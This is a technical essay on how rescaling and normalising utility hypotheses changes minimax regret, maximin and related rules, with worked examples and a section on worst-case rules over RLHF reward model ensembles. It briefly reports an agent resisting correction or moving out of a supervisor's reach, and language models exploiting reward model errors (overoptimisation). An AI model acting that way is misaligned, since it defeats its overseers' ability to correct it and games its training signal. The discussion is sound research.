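The invariance proof replaces R with mR + c, where m is positive. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, the constant adds c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c/(1 − γ) to every policy's total, so each V becomes mV + c/(1 − γ), and both m and the constant cancel. Turner extends this to undiscounted rewards by taking the limit as γ approaches 1.

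Negating the reward function turns the best policy into the worst. Under −R, the policy's total is −V^π, the highest total is −V^min and the lowest is −V*. The proportional regret is then

(V^π − V^min) / (V* − V^min) = 1 − (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^min)

So a policy that loses 30% of the attainable value under R loses 70% under −R.

No policy can guarantee losing less than half the attainable value if the candidate reward functions include both some R and a reversed copy, −mR + c, and policies differ in value under R. Shifts and rescalings don't change proportional regret, so the reversed copy counts as −R. A policy with proportional regret p under R therefore has proportional regret 1 − p under the reversed copy, and these cannot both be below 1/2.

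Reversed copies are easy to include by accident. Turner shows that they are present if the agent has a meaningful choice to make and the set contains every way of giving the states rewards between two fixed limits, as it might if the designers knew nothing about the task. The bound can also be exact. For example, if there are two states, each candidate function rewards a different one, and rewards are undiscounted, an agent that alternates between the states loses exactly half.

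The feeds come close to this case. A reversed copy of hypothesis 1 is 11 − u₁, which gives X, Y and Z the values 1, 5 and 9. Hypothesis 2 gives the same values except that Y is worth 6, and this difference lets the best lottery get down to 4/9. If Y were worth 5 under hypothesis 2, no lottery could get below 1/2.

How discouraging this is depends on whether the reversed function belongs in the set. For the recommendation system, including it would mean treating it as a real possibility that viewers want the opposite of everything they appear to want, which Regan and Boutilier's questions to the user would soon rule out.

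The theorem also assumes that the policy cannot respond to the true reward function. Turner relaxes this assumption by letting a supervisor replace the agent's policy after t steps with one that is optimal for the true function. If the agent has until then stayed in states from which it can certainly return to its starting state within k steps, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), whatever the true function is. With γ = 0.99, this bound is just under 0.1 when t + k = 10 and passes 1/2 when t + k reaches 69.

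Turner admits that such a supervisor is unrealistic, since an agent might resist correction or move out of reach. Correction also doesn't help if the agent must make an irreversible choice before being corrected, and in one of Turner's environments the worst-case loss is then total.

### Wilson's other denominators

Other quantities besides the range also grow with the unit. *Scale-Invariant Variations of Max Regret* (Wilson, 2024) introduced four denominators for problems in which options have scores on several objectives and each hypothesis is a list of weights w. The later paper on two families, used above for part of the proof for ordinary regret, generalises these denominators.

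The condition on the denominator D is that multiplying all the weights by a positive number r must multiply it by r too:

D(r·w) = r·D(w)

Regret also grows by a factor of r, so the ratio stays the same. The modeller therefore doesn't need to bound the set of weights. Adding every rescaled copy of every hypothesis made ordinary regret infinite, but here all copies of a hypothesis have the same score, so including them doesn't change the result.

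To compare the four denominators, suppose three options score (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2) on two objectives. A hypothesis that gives each objective a weight of 1 assigns them utilities of 4, 3 and 2, so the middle option has a regret of 1.

| Denominator | Definition | Value | Score of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Mean regret of all the options | 1 | 1 |
| D1 | Best utility minus worst utility | 2 | 1/2 |
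| D2 | Best utility minus that of an artificial option with the lowest score on each objective, (0, 0) | 4 | 1/4 |
| D3 | Utility of an artificial option with the highest score on each objective, (4, 2), minus that of (0, 0) | 6 | 1/6 |

D1 gives range-normalised regret. D3 corresponds to rescaling each objective to a range of 1 and then using ordinary regret, as many analysts do by hand when one column is in euros and another in hours.

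Wilson's first family divides by an aggregate of all the options' regrets. The aggregate can be the mean (D0), the maximum (D1) or any *ordered weighted average*, which sorts the regrets and attaches a fixed weight to each rank. The second family builds an artificial option by aggregating the scores on each objective, and divides by that option's regret. Using the mean gives D0 again, and using the minimum gives D2. This second aggregate cannot exceed the mean, or the artificial option could be better than every real one and make the denominator negative. D3 belongs to neither family. Only the first family works directly with utilities alone, so only that family applies to the feeds.

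Wilson then asks whether a change that should favour an option can make its score worse. There are three such changes, and the table shows whether each denominator guarantees that the option's score does not rise:

| Change | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The option itself improves | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Other options get worse, but the best utility stays the same | yes | yes | yes | no |
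| The best option gets worse but remains the best | only for scores up to 1 | yes | yes | no |

Every member of the first family does at least as well as D0. Wilson shows that among continuous aggregates, only the maximum and its multiples give the third guarantee without restriction. Every member of the second family gives the second guarantee, and the third for scores up to 1. The first guarantee holds for scores up to a limit that depends on how much the aggregate changes when one option changes.

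D0 fails because an option's score can get worse when the option moves closer to the best. If three options have utilities of 10, 8 and 0, the last one has a regret of 10 and the mean regret is 4, so its score is 10/4, or 2.5. Lowering the best utility to 9 reduces the last option's regret to 9, but the mean regret falls to 10/3, so its score rises to 2.7. D0 scores always average 1, so when the second option's score improves, the last option's must get worse.

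With D3, an option's score can worsen just because a rival got worse, which is harder to excuse. In the example with objectives, suppose the third option drops from (0, 2) to (0, 1). The highest score on the second objective is now 1, so D3 falls from 6 to 5 and the score of (2, 1) worsens from 1/6 to 1/5.

### A feed that nobody would choose

Let W now be a new feed, worth −30 under hypothesis 1 and 5 under hypothesis 2. W is worse than Y under both, so it is never the best feed. The ordinary regrets of X, Y and Z therefore stay the same, and minimax regret still chooses Y.

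| Feed | Utilities | Ordinary regrets | Range-normalised regrets | Largest range-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10, 1) | (0, 8) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Y | (6, 6) | (4, 3) | (0.1, 0.375) | 0.375 |
| Z | (2, 9) | (8, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 |
| W | (−30, 5) | (40, 4) | (1, 0.5) | 1 |

Adding feed W switches the choice under range-normalised regret from Y to Z, even though W is not the best feed under any hypothesis. Range-normalised regret therefore violates special row adjunction, the weak form of menu independence that minimax regret satisfies. Adding V moved the choice under minimax regret in the same direction, but V was the best feed under hypothesis 2.

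W has this effect because it stretches the range of hypothesis 1 from 8 to 40, which divides every regret under that hypothesis by 5. For the choice among X, Y and Z, this is equivalent to multiplying hypothesis 2 by 5, and we already know that minimax regret moves to Z once that multiplier exceeds 8/3. The switch happens when W's utility under hypothesis 1 falls below about −11.3. So the rule still uses a conversion rate between the two hypotheses, and that rate now depends partly on the worst options on the menu.

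Wilson's monotonicity properties do not rule this out. Making W worse never harms another feed's score. It lowers Y's largest regret from 0.5 to 0.375, but it lowers Z's from 1 to 0.2, so Z overtakes Y. Anyone who wants the company to choose Z can therefore propose a feed that is disastrous under hypothesis 1, the hypothesis that counts against Z.

Dividing by the median regret, which is less sensitive to an added option, helps a little. The median is an ordered weighted average, so it belongs to Wilson's first family. With W on the menu, the medians are 6 and 3.5, which gives Y a largest score of 0.86 and Z one of 1.33. The rule still chooses Y, and would do so even if W were worth −3,000. With three copies of W, however, it chooses Z. Dividing by the mean doesn't help even with one copy, since Z then scores 0.62 and Y 0.8.

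The range could also exclude options like W. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) develops a measure that normalises utilities over the Pareto frontier, which here means the options for which no other option is at least as good under both hypotheses and better under at least one. W is not on the frontier because Y beats it, so the choice stays with Y. But a feed worth (−30, 9.1) is on the frontier because it beats Z under hypothesis 2, if only by 0.1, and adding it still switches the choice away from Y.

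We can also fix the range once, over a set that does not change with the menu. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, work out what this costs for *relative utilitarianism*, which ranks options by the sum of their 0–1 utilities. They consider two versions:

- **Range taken over the menu.** The ranking ignores preferences about options outside the menu, but it can change when the menu does.
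- **Range taken over all possible alternatives.** The ranking is independent of the menu, but it depends on options that nobody can currently choose.

Their other conditions are stronger versions of Arrow's, and, as in Arrow's impossibility theorem, no rule that meets them can avoid both drawbacks. Maximin on 0–1 utilities has the same trade-off. The company gets Z from the start if the fixed set includes W, and Y if it doesn't. Adding W to the menu then can't change the choice, but somebody has to decide which feeds count as possible. Turner's proportional regret uses every policy available in the environment as the fixed set, so a new way for the agent to cause a disaster can have the same effect as W.

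Sprumont (2012), in *On relative egalitarianism*, accepts menu dependence more readily. The rule applies leximin to utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it is range-normalised regret with a way to break ties. Under one of its axioms, adding options can change the ranking only if they are better than someone's best option or worse than someone's worst. W is worse than the worst feed under hypothesis 1, so the axiom allows the switch.

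Sprumont defends the rule by arguing that extreme options show which of the others are compromises. If one person prefers a to b, another prefers b to a, and no other options are available, a and b should tie. Adding c, which the first person likes least and the second likes most, makes b the middle option for both people, and Sprumont thinks society should then prefer b to a. But Sprumont offers no compelling ethical reason why adding less extreme options should leave the ranking unchanged, only that this makes the rule simpler to use. Sprumont also calls the choice of the reference set a fundamental ethical issue.

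Sprumont's rule derives from the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* to bargaining problems, in which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. For example, the lottery of 8/9 on Y and 1/9 on X gives each hypothesis 5/9 of its range. *Collective decisions under uncertainty* (2025) characterises a broader class of rules, which score an option by its lowest weighted sum of 0–1 utilities across all the weightings allowed. Such a rule is relative utilitarianism if only equal weights are allowed, and maximin on 0–1 utilities if every weighting is allowed.

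### Do equal ranges assume equal stakes?

Range normalisation treats the drop from the best outcome to the worst as equally bad under every hypothesis. One can see this as a convention with no content. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows that any preferences over lotteries that are not completely indifferent have a utility function with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. The normalisation therefore loses no information about any single hypothesis. If the hypotheses have no common unit, it also can't misstate their relative stakes, because there is no fact about those stakes. An agent that has to choose needs some conversion rate, and this one treats every hypothesis alike and uses only the preferences under each.

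Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, reports that some form of normalisation is also standard in computational social choice, often with each agent's utilities for all the items summing to one. Aziz also asks why anyone should use normalised utilities when the real ones are not normalised.

An example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce shows why that question matters. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. When the menu contains only x and y, 0–1 normalisation makes one toy count as much as a life. The normalised utilities then sum to four under x and one under y, and the two options tie under maximin. Summing and maximin both choose y if the reference set also contains, for each of the four, an alternative in which that child dies, because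 losing one toy is then a tiny part of that child's range. This version still assumes equal stakes, but the assumption is now that the range from dying to having 1,001 toys is equally important for every child, which is far easier to accept.

The problem is worse when a hypothesis has little at stake. If we add a third hypothesis under which all three feeds are equally good, its regrets are all 0 and the agent still chooses Y. If Z is then made 0.001 better than the other two under that hypothesis, X and Y both have a range-normalised regret of 1 under it. Z already had a regret of 1 under hypothesis 1, so all three feeds tie on maximum regret, and Sprumont's tie-break picks Z.

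A defender can reply that 0.001 has no meaning on an arbitrary scale, since the same preferences could give Z an advantage of 1,000. That is correct, so no rule invariant to separate rescaling can gradually reduce a hypothesis's influence as its stakes shrink. The hypothesis has the same influence at 1,000 and at 0.001, and none at 0. Anyone who thinks a nearly indifferent hypothesis should count for less already believes that some comparison of units is possible.

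Anyone arguing from neutrality also has to explain why we should equalise the range. With W on the menu, dividing by the range selects Z and dividing by the median regret selects Y. Both methods ignore all separate shifts and scalings, and both treat the hypotheses alike, so we cannot use invariance or symmetry to choose between them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which treats cooperation between distant agents as a bargaining problem, points out that every outcome on the Pareto frontier maximises the weighted sum of utilities under some weights. It therefore argues for choosing a bargaining solution directly, without normalising first. That makes the disputed judgement explicit but does not remove it. Karni and Weymark also make the judgement explicit in their characterisation of relative utilitarianism. They assume that when two people have opposed preferences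 of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, society should be impartial between the two, and they measure strength on the 0–1 scale.

We think equal ranges are a substantive assumption, reasonable only when the reference set is broad and nobody knows anything about the relative stakes. If the company has even a rough idea of them, it should use that knowledge. On the original menu, an approximate conversion rate is enough for minimax regret to select Y. Range normalisation sets that rate at 1 before W is added and at 5 afterwards, though the company has learned nothing about what viewers want.

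## Calculations of how much rescaling changes minimax regret

A modeller with no good reason to prefer one normalisation can still calculate how much the choice of option depends on it. For the three feeds, minimax regret chose Y whenever the multiplier on hypothesis 2 was between 1/2 and 8/3. In *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling* (2023), Wilson worked out such limits for a class of problems in which options have scores on several objectives and each utility hypothesis is a list of weights.

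### Profit in euros or in cents

Wilson's example is a choice between two versions of a product, each with a reputation score and an expected profit in euros per unit sold. Version α is (20, 2) and version β is (44, 1), so β has 24 more points of reputation and €1 less profit. The user has already answered one question, saying that α is at least as good as (24, 1). Since α has 4 fewer points than (24, 1) and €1 more profit, the user values a point of reputation at no more than 25 cents.

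Let w₁ be the weight on reputation and w₂ the weight on profit. The answer means w₂ is at least 4w₁. If the weights must also sum to one, the feasible hypotheses lie on a line from u = (0, 1), where reputation is worthless, to v = (1/5, 4/5), where a point of reputation is worth 25 cents. An option's largest regret always occurs at a corner of the feasible set, so we only need to check u and v. Under u, α is worth 2 and β is worth 1, so β has a regret of 1. Under v, α is worth 5.6 and β is worth 9.6, so α has a regret of 4, and β is the minimax regret choice.

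If the profits are instead written in cents, the options become (20, 200) and (44, 100), and the user's answer means that w₂ is at least w₁/25. The corners are (0, 1) and (25/26, 1/26). β falls short by 100 under the first, and α falls short by (24 · 25 − 100)/26, or about 19.2, under the second, so minimax regret chooses α.

| Unit of profit | Largest regret of α | Largest regret of β | Choice |
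|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | 4 | 1 | β |
| Cent | 19.2 | 100 | α |
| Hundredth of a cent | 20.0 | 10,000 | α |

The products and the user's answer are the same in every row. The choice switches when the unit is 6.25 cents.

To see why, let σᵢ be the size of the new unit of objective i, measured in the old one. Moving from euros to cents gives σ = (1, 0.01). The scores on objective i are divided by σᵢ, so we have to multiply its weight by σᵢ to represent the same preferences. The new weights sum to w·σ = w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂, which is usually not one. Dividing them by w·σ restores the sum, but it also divides every utility under that hypothesis, and hence every regret:

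new regret of x under w = (old regret of x under w) / (w·σ)

A change of units rescales each hypothesis separately, because the multiplier 1/(w·σ) differs between hypotheses. In the example, u·σ is 0.01 and v·σ is 0.208, so the multipliers are 100 and about 4.8. β's regret rises from 1 to 100, and α's rises from 4 to 19.2.

The quantity w·σ is the value, under hypothesis w, of a bundle that contains one new unit of each objective. Making the weights sum to one therefore measures regret in bundles. With profit in euros, the bundle is one point of reputation plus €1, worth €1 under u and €1.25 under v. Choosing β loses €1 under u, or one bundle, and choosing α loses the equivalent of €5 under v, or four bundles. With profit in cents, the bundle is one point plus one cent, worth 1 cent under u and 26 cents under v. The normalisation therefore assumes that some bundle is equally valuable under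 every hypothesis, and the units determine which bundle.

Wilson also considers letting each weight take any value from 0 to 1, without requiring a fixed sum. The largest regrets are then 5 for α and 1 for β with euros, and 20 for α and 100 for β with cents, so minimax regret still switches from β to α.

### How far a change of units can go

As the unit of profit shrinks, the bundle approaches a single point of reputation. The largest regret of α approaches 20, because €5 is worth 20 points under v. The largest regret of β grows without limit, because points are worthless under u and cannot make up for €1. As the unit of profit grows, the bundle becomes almost all money, and the ratio of α's largest regret to β's approaches 5 to 1. So α's largest regret is never more than five times β's, but there is no limit to how many times larger β's can be.

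Wilson proves when this can happen in general. The ratio of x's largest regret to y's can grow without limit exactly when some corner w of the feasible set meets two conditions:

- x is not the best option under w.
- y is the best option under w, and under every other corner that gives zero weight to all the objectives that w ignores.

The proof uses the multiplier 1/(w·σ), which becomes arbitrarily large only if the units of all the objectives that count under w shrink together. The same change inflates the regrets under any other corner that counts only those objectives, so y must have no regret there either. In the example, w is u, x is β and y is α.

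When every corner gives some weight to every objective, rescaling has a limited effect. Let Lᵢ and Hᵢ be the lowest and highest feasible weights on objective i. Wilson shows that a change of units can multiply or divide the ratio of two options' largest regrets by at most the largest Hᵢ/Lᵢ. This gives no bound in the original example, where the lowest weight on reputation is zero. But suppose the user also tells us that a point of reputation is worth at least about 3 cents, so that w₁ is at least 0.03 with profit in euros. The largest regrets are now 4 for α and 0.25 for β, a ratio of 16. The weight on reputation runs from 0.03 to 0.2, a factor of about 6.7, and the weight on profit varies much less. No change of units can bring the ratio below 16/6.7, or about 2.4, so β has the smaller largest regret whatever the units.

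If the user cannot answer such a question, Wilson suggests choosing a range of reasonable units and computing each option's highest and lowest maximum regret over that range. Multiplying all the σᵢ by the same number changes every regret in the same proportion, so Wilson first rescales them to a fixed sum. This step needs care because it makes the result depend on the starting units. Suppose the range covers every unit of profit from a cent to a euro. An analyst who starts in euros gets a highest maximum regret of 9.7 for α and 50.5 for β, and so prefers α, while one who starts in cents gets 202 for α and 100 for β, and so prefers β.

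Ratios do not have this problem. Over the same range, β's largest regret is between 0.25 and 5.2 times α's, whatever units the analyst starts with. Wilson recommends computing these ratios too, since they can show that an option is never far from the minimax regret choice. Here α's largest regret is at most 4 times the minimum, and β's is at most 5.2 times the minimum.

### Anchor outcomes in utility elicitation

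Systems that ask people about their preferences often use minimax regret both to choose an option and to decide when to stop asking. The scale then affects both decisions. With a stopping threshold of 2, a system working in euros would recommend β immediately, while one working in cents would keep asking questions.

Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, fix the scale with two anchor outcomes, the best and the worst. Their system is given the probability of each outcome under each decision, but not the user's utilities for the outcomes. It asks whether the user would prefer some outcome to a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst one otherwise. A "yes" means the outcome's utility is above l, and a "no" means it is at most l. The answers have this meaning only if the worst outcome has utility 0 and the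 best has utility 1 under every hypothesis. This is range normalisation again, but over a fixed set of outcomes, so adding a decision to the menu does not change the scale.

Other anchors would describe the same preferences equally well and could lead to a different choice. Suppose a travel planner has to choose between itineraries P and Q, with these invented utilities under two hypotheses:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
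|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Arriving three hours late | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The largest regrets are 0.2 for P and 0.3 for Q, so the planner chooses P. If it assigned utility 1 to arriving three hours late instead of to the best outcome, it would divide the first column by 0.9 and the second by 0.45. The largest regrets would become 0.44 for P and 0.33 for Q, and the planner would choose Q.

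Wang and Boutilier tested their questions on simulated auctions. In the smaller version, an agent bids for three goods at one of three levels each, which gives 27 decisions and 8 possible outcomes. They drew 40 random utility functions and allowed 40 questions for each. The best strategy chose the question with the largest expected reduction in maximum regret. On average, it guaranteed regret below 0.1 within 20 questions and about 0.04 within 40. The actual loss was below 0.1 after 5 questions and near zero within 20.

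A strategy that judged each question by its less helpful answer did very badly. It stalled after at most five questions, with an average guarantee of 0.8 and an actual loss of 0.3, because by then every question had a possible answer that would not reduce the maximum regret. Worst-case reasoning may still suit the final decision, even though it worked poorly for choosing questions here.

Price is another kind of common unit in the auctions. The agent's utility is the value of the goods it wins minus the price it pays, so a given price reduces utility by the same amount under every hypothesis. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) handles conversion between scales more explicitly, though within a single utility function. It splits the function into parts that each depend on a few attributes, then multiplies the regret in each part by the difference between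 the utilities of that part's top and bottom levels.

*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) assumes that utilities are non-negative and remarks that nothing critical depends on this. That is correct for minimax regret, because a utility function can be made non-negative by adding a constant, which doesn't change regret. Under maximin, however, adding a different constant for each hypothesis could change which option is chosen.

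### Bounds on rewards in sequential problems

For sequential choice, Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for every action in every state. They ask whether one of these rewards is at least the midpoint of its current interval, so either answer halves the interval. They point out that the question can be posed as a gamble like Wang and Boutilier's, in which case the anchors fix the scale here too.

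One experiment compared minimax regret with maximin on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. Each rule chose a policy after every question and was tested with two ways of selecting questions. One halves the widest reward interval. The other, the *current solution* strategy, gives more weight to rewards often collected by the chosen policy or by the policy that would outperform it most.

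Minimax regret with current-solution questions found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a near-optimal one after fewer than 50. Its policies also had much lower true regret than the maximin policies. Except at the very beginning, it even achieved a higher worst-case value than maximin, which is surprising because maximin maximises that value. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to better questions. The questions concentrated on the rewards that mattered, although they reduced the total width of the intervals only to 67.8% of its original value, compared with 15.6% when minimax regret used widest-interval questions.

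The shape of the reward set also puts maximin at a disadvantage. When each reward has its own independent bounds, the worst case for every policy is that all rewards are at their lower bounds. Maximin therefore finds the best policy for that one reward function and ignores the upper bounds. Minimax regret uses both bounds, because a policy's regret is highest when rewards are at their lower bounds where the policy spends more time than its best rival, and at their upper bounds where the rival spends more.

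A second test involved dividing three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed, a problem with 900 state–action pairs. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions. By then, the questions asked under minimax regret had covered only 12% of the pairs, compared with 68% under maximin with the same kind of question. However, maximin takes much less computation because it requires solving only two linear programs.

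*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) found more even results on random data outside sequential choice. Questions designed for minimax regret led to lower worst-case regret, and questions designed for maximin led to higher worst-case utility. None of these experiments measures sensitivity to scale, because they compare the rules and questions on a given scale without rescaling each hypothesis separately.

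Low regret also does not mean that the system has learned what the user wants. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* notes that a regret bound for one set of feasible policies does not generally carry over to another. The current-solution strategy left two thirds of the reward uncertainty unresolved, so adding a new action could make the scale matter again, even if the scale made no difference with the original actions.

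### Preferences alone do not bound regret

Regan and Boutilier assume a bounded set of reward functions, as do Oh and Kim (2012) in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. Comparisons between options cannot supply the bound. If a user prefers policy f to policy g, and a reward function r gives f at least as high an expected total as g, then so does every positive multiple of r. Observed behaviour cannot supply the bound either, because a policy that is optimal under r is also optimal under every positive multiple of r. Constraints of this kind therefore allow every positive multiple of each feasible function, so the largest regret of any policy is either zero or infinite, as with the rescaled copies considered earlier.

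Only the largest multiple that a bound allows affects the worst case, so choosing a bound amounts to choosing how much is at stake under each hypothesis.

The earlier choice between G = (6, 0) and H = (0, 16) shows the effect. One hypothesis counts only the first objective and the other counts both equally. Suppose that for each hypothesis we allow all multiples of its weights up to some limit:

| Limit on the weights | G's advantage under the first hypothesis | H's advantage under the second | Choice |
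|---|---|---|---|
| Sum at most one | 6 | 5 | G |
| Length at most one | 6 | 7.07 | H |
| Each weight at most one | 6 | 10 | H |

Limiting each weight separately favours the second hypothesis because both of its weights can be at the maximum. In a sequential problem, setting the same limit on every reward similarly raises the stakes of hypotheses that reward many states, compared with limiting the sum of the rewards. This may be reasonable, but a programmer who sets every limit to 1 only to get a finite answer has probably not considered this effect.

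Oh and Kim first find every policy that is optimal under some feasible reward function, then use those policies to compute minimax regret. The first step took most of the running time in their tests, and it found about 10,700 policies on average for problems with 64 states, 5 actions and four unknown reward parameters. Scaling each reward function separately does not change which policies are optimal under it, so an analyst could find these policies once and repeat only the second step with different scalings to see whether the recommendation changes.

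Checks like this are still optional in practice. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) lets the reward function differ between possible models and defines regret as the plain loss in value, the quantity Turner objected to. Wilson's later denominators remove the dependence on units, but each relies on its own assumption about stakes.

If every plausible scale gives the same recommendation, nobody has to decide which scale is right. If the recommendation changes, the calculation shows how precisely we would need to compare the stakes, but it doesn't provide that comparison. In the product example, regret is €5 for α and €1 for β when measured in money, but 20 points for α and infinite for β when measured in reputation. Measuring in money assumes that a euro matters equally under both hypotheses, while measuring in reputation assumes that a point does.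 Even a precise measurement of the user's willingness to trade points for euros would not determine which assumption to make.

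## Worst-case rules over learned reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, rather than asking them to assign a utility to every possible answer. They train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to give answers that score well. A reward model is a utility hypothesis learned from data, and several groups of researchers have trained more than one and applied a worst-case rule to them. Whether that makes sense depends on how far the comparisons determine each reward model's zero and unit.

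### What pairwise comparisons determine

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ is

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the option with the higher reward has a 73% probability, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

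The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that we can therefore add any constant C(x) to the rewards of all answers to prompt x without changing the predicted probabilities. Each prompt has its own arbitrary zero, which more data cannot determine because people never compare answers to different prompts.

The unit is a different matter. If people prefer y₂ 73% of the time, the difference in reward has to be 1. But this is only because the formula assumes a fixed amount of randomness in people's choices. Suppose an annotator's real utility is u, and the annotator judges it with random errors of typical size s. The probability of choosing y₂ is then σ((u(x, y₂) − u(x, y₁))/s), and the learned reward is

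r(x, y) = u(x, y)/s + C(x)

An annotator who cares twice as much as another and makes errors twice as large chooses each answer exactly as often. Repeating the question does not distinguish the two annotators, because it only improves the estimate of the probability they share. Reward models trained on different annotators can therefore each have their own scale and a different shift for each prompt.

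### Taking the minimum over reward models

Suppose two reward models score two answers to the same prompt. Answer A gets 2.5 from the first model and 0 from the second, and answer B gets 1 from both. The lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so maximin chooses B. Now add 3 to all of the second model's scores for this prompt. The second model still predicts that people prefer B to A 73% of the time, so it fits the data exactly as well as before. But the lowest scores are now 2.5 for A and 1 for B, so maximin chooses A.

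The constants cancel in regret, as the earlier proof showed for any shift. They also cancel if we subtract a fixed reference answer's score from each score. Let C and D be two possible reference answers, with scores (0.5, 0.5) and (0, −1.5) before the shift.

| What the rule uses | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score, original constants | 0 | 1 | B |
| Lowest score, second model shifted by 3 | 2.5 | 1 | A |
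| Largest regret, either version | 1 | 1.5 | A |
| Lowest gain over C, either version | −0.5 | 0.5 | B |
| Lowest gain over D, either version | 1.5 | 1 | A |

If the constants are very far apart, the same model gives the minimum for every response to a given prompt. The worst-case rule then ranks the responses as that model does, and which model this is may vary from prompt to prompt.

Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but subtracting a penalty for disagreement does not. Before the shift, the variance between the two models' scores is about 1.56 for A and 0 for B. Afterwards it is about 0.06 for A and 2.25 for B, so the larger penalty would move from A to B.

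### Two ensemble experiments from 2023

Reward models make mistakes, and a language model trained against one tends to exploit those mistakes. Its score keeps rising while its answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. One defence is to train several reward models (an *ensemble*) and trust a high score only if they all give one.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models. A larger "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of answers. The ensemble members, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. In some runs the researchers mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They scored each answer by the minimum of the five rewards, the mean, or the mean minus a multiple of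 the variance.

In the first test, the language model produced up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the one with the highest score. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three methods raised the final gold score above the average for a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still overoptimised, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

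The second test used reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough with these methods, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

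Coste and colleagues define the worst-case reward as the minimum of the five models' scores, which is meaningful only if the models' constants roughly agree. They probably did, because all five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, differing only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. With clean labels, the variance between their scores also started out small, which would be unlikely if the constants were far apart. However, all five models estimated the same set of preferences, and the constants would be less likely to agree if each model estimated a different person's preferences.

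Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median "meaningless" when the reward models have different additive constants. To fix the constants, they added a small penalty during training on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so training can bring their sum to zero without making the predictions worse. If the difference is d, the preferred answer then gets d/2 and the other gets −d/2.

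This amounts to measuring each reward from the midpoint of the pair. In the example, A's scores become (0.75, −0.5) and B's (−0.75, 0.5), so maximin now picks A, as minimax regret does. The two rules now always agree when the models prefer different answers in a pair, because each answer's lowest score is minus half its largest regret. The zero point is less reliable on new prompts, because the reward model has to extrapolate it.

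To study how reward models differ, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Their accuracy on held-out human comparisons was almost identical, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

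On a summarisation task at the largest size, the researchers had each ensemble choose among sampled summaries and compared its choice with the original model's output. The mean of five separately pretrained reward models won 90% of these comparisons, as judged by a larger reward model. Five that shared their pretraining won 87.3%, and single reward models averaged 85.3%. Taking the minimum did worse overall than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. But the differences between the methods were small, and the minimum slightly beat the mean at the smaller sizes on this task.

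The minimum did well in one study and poorly in the other, but we cannot attribute this to the constants, because the studies also used different data, models and judges. Whatever constants are chosen, taking the minimum does not correct a mistake that every reward model makes. In the second study, about 8% of the answers in the human data for a helpful assistant were lists. After training against the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%, because the reward models all gave lists high scores.

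Later work has mostly tried to reduce the time and memory that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with several output layers, and finds that it works as well as a full ensemble with less of both. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes averaging the parameters of several reward models to produce a single reward function. With only one function, the constants no longer matter and there is no worst case to take across models.

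### Measuring reward from a reference

An advantage of a fixed reference over regret is that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. But as C and D show, changing the reference can reverse the choice. Using C as the reference assumes that C is equally good under both reward models, and nothing in the comparisons supports this.

The same correction works for whole policies. A language model is a policy that gives each possible answer some probability, and its value under reward model i is its expected reward over the prompts people send. Changing the constants adds the average of Cᵢ(x) to the value of every policy, including a reference policy such as the original model, so each policy's gain over the reference stays the same.

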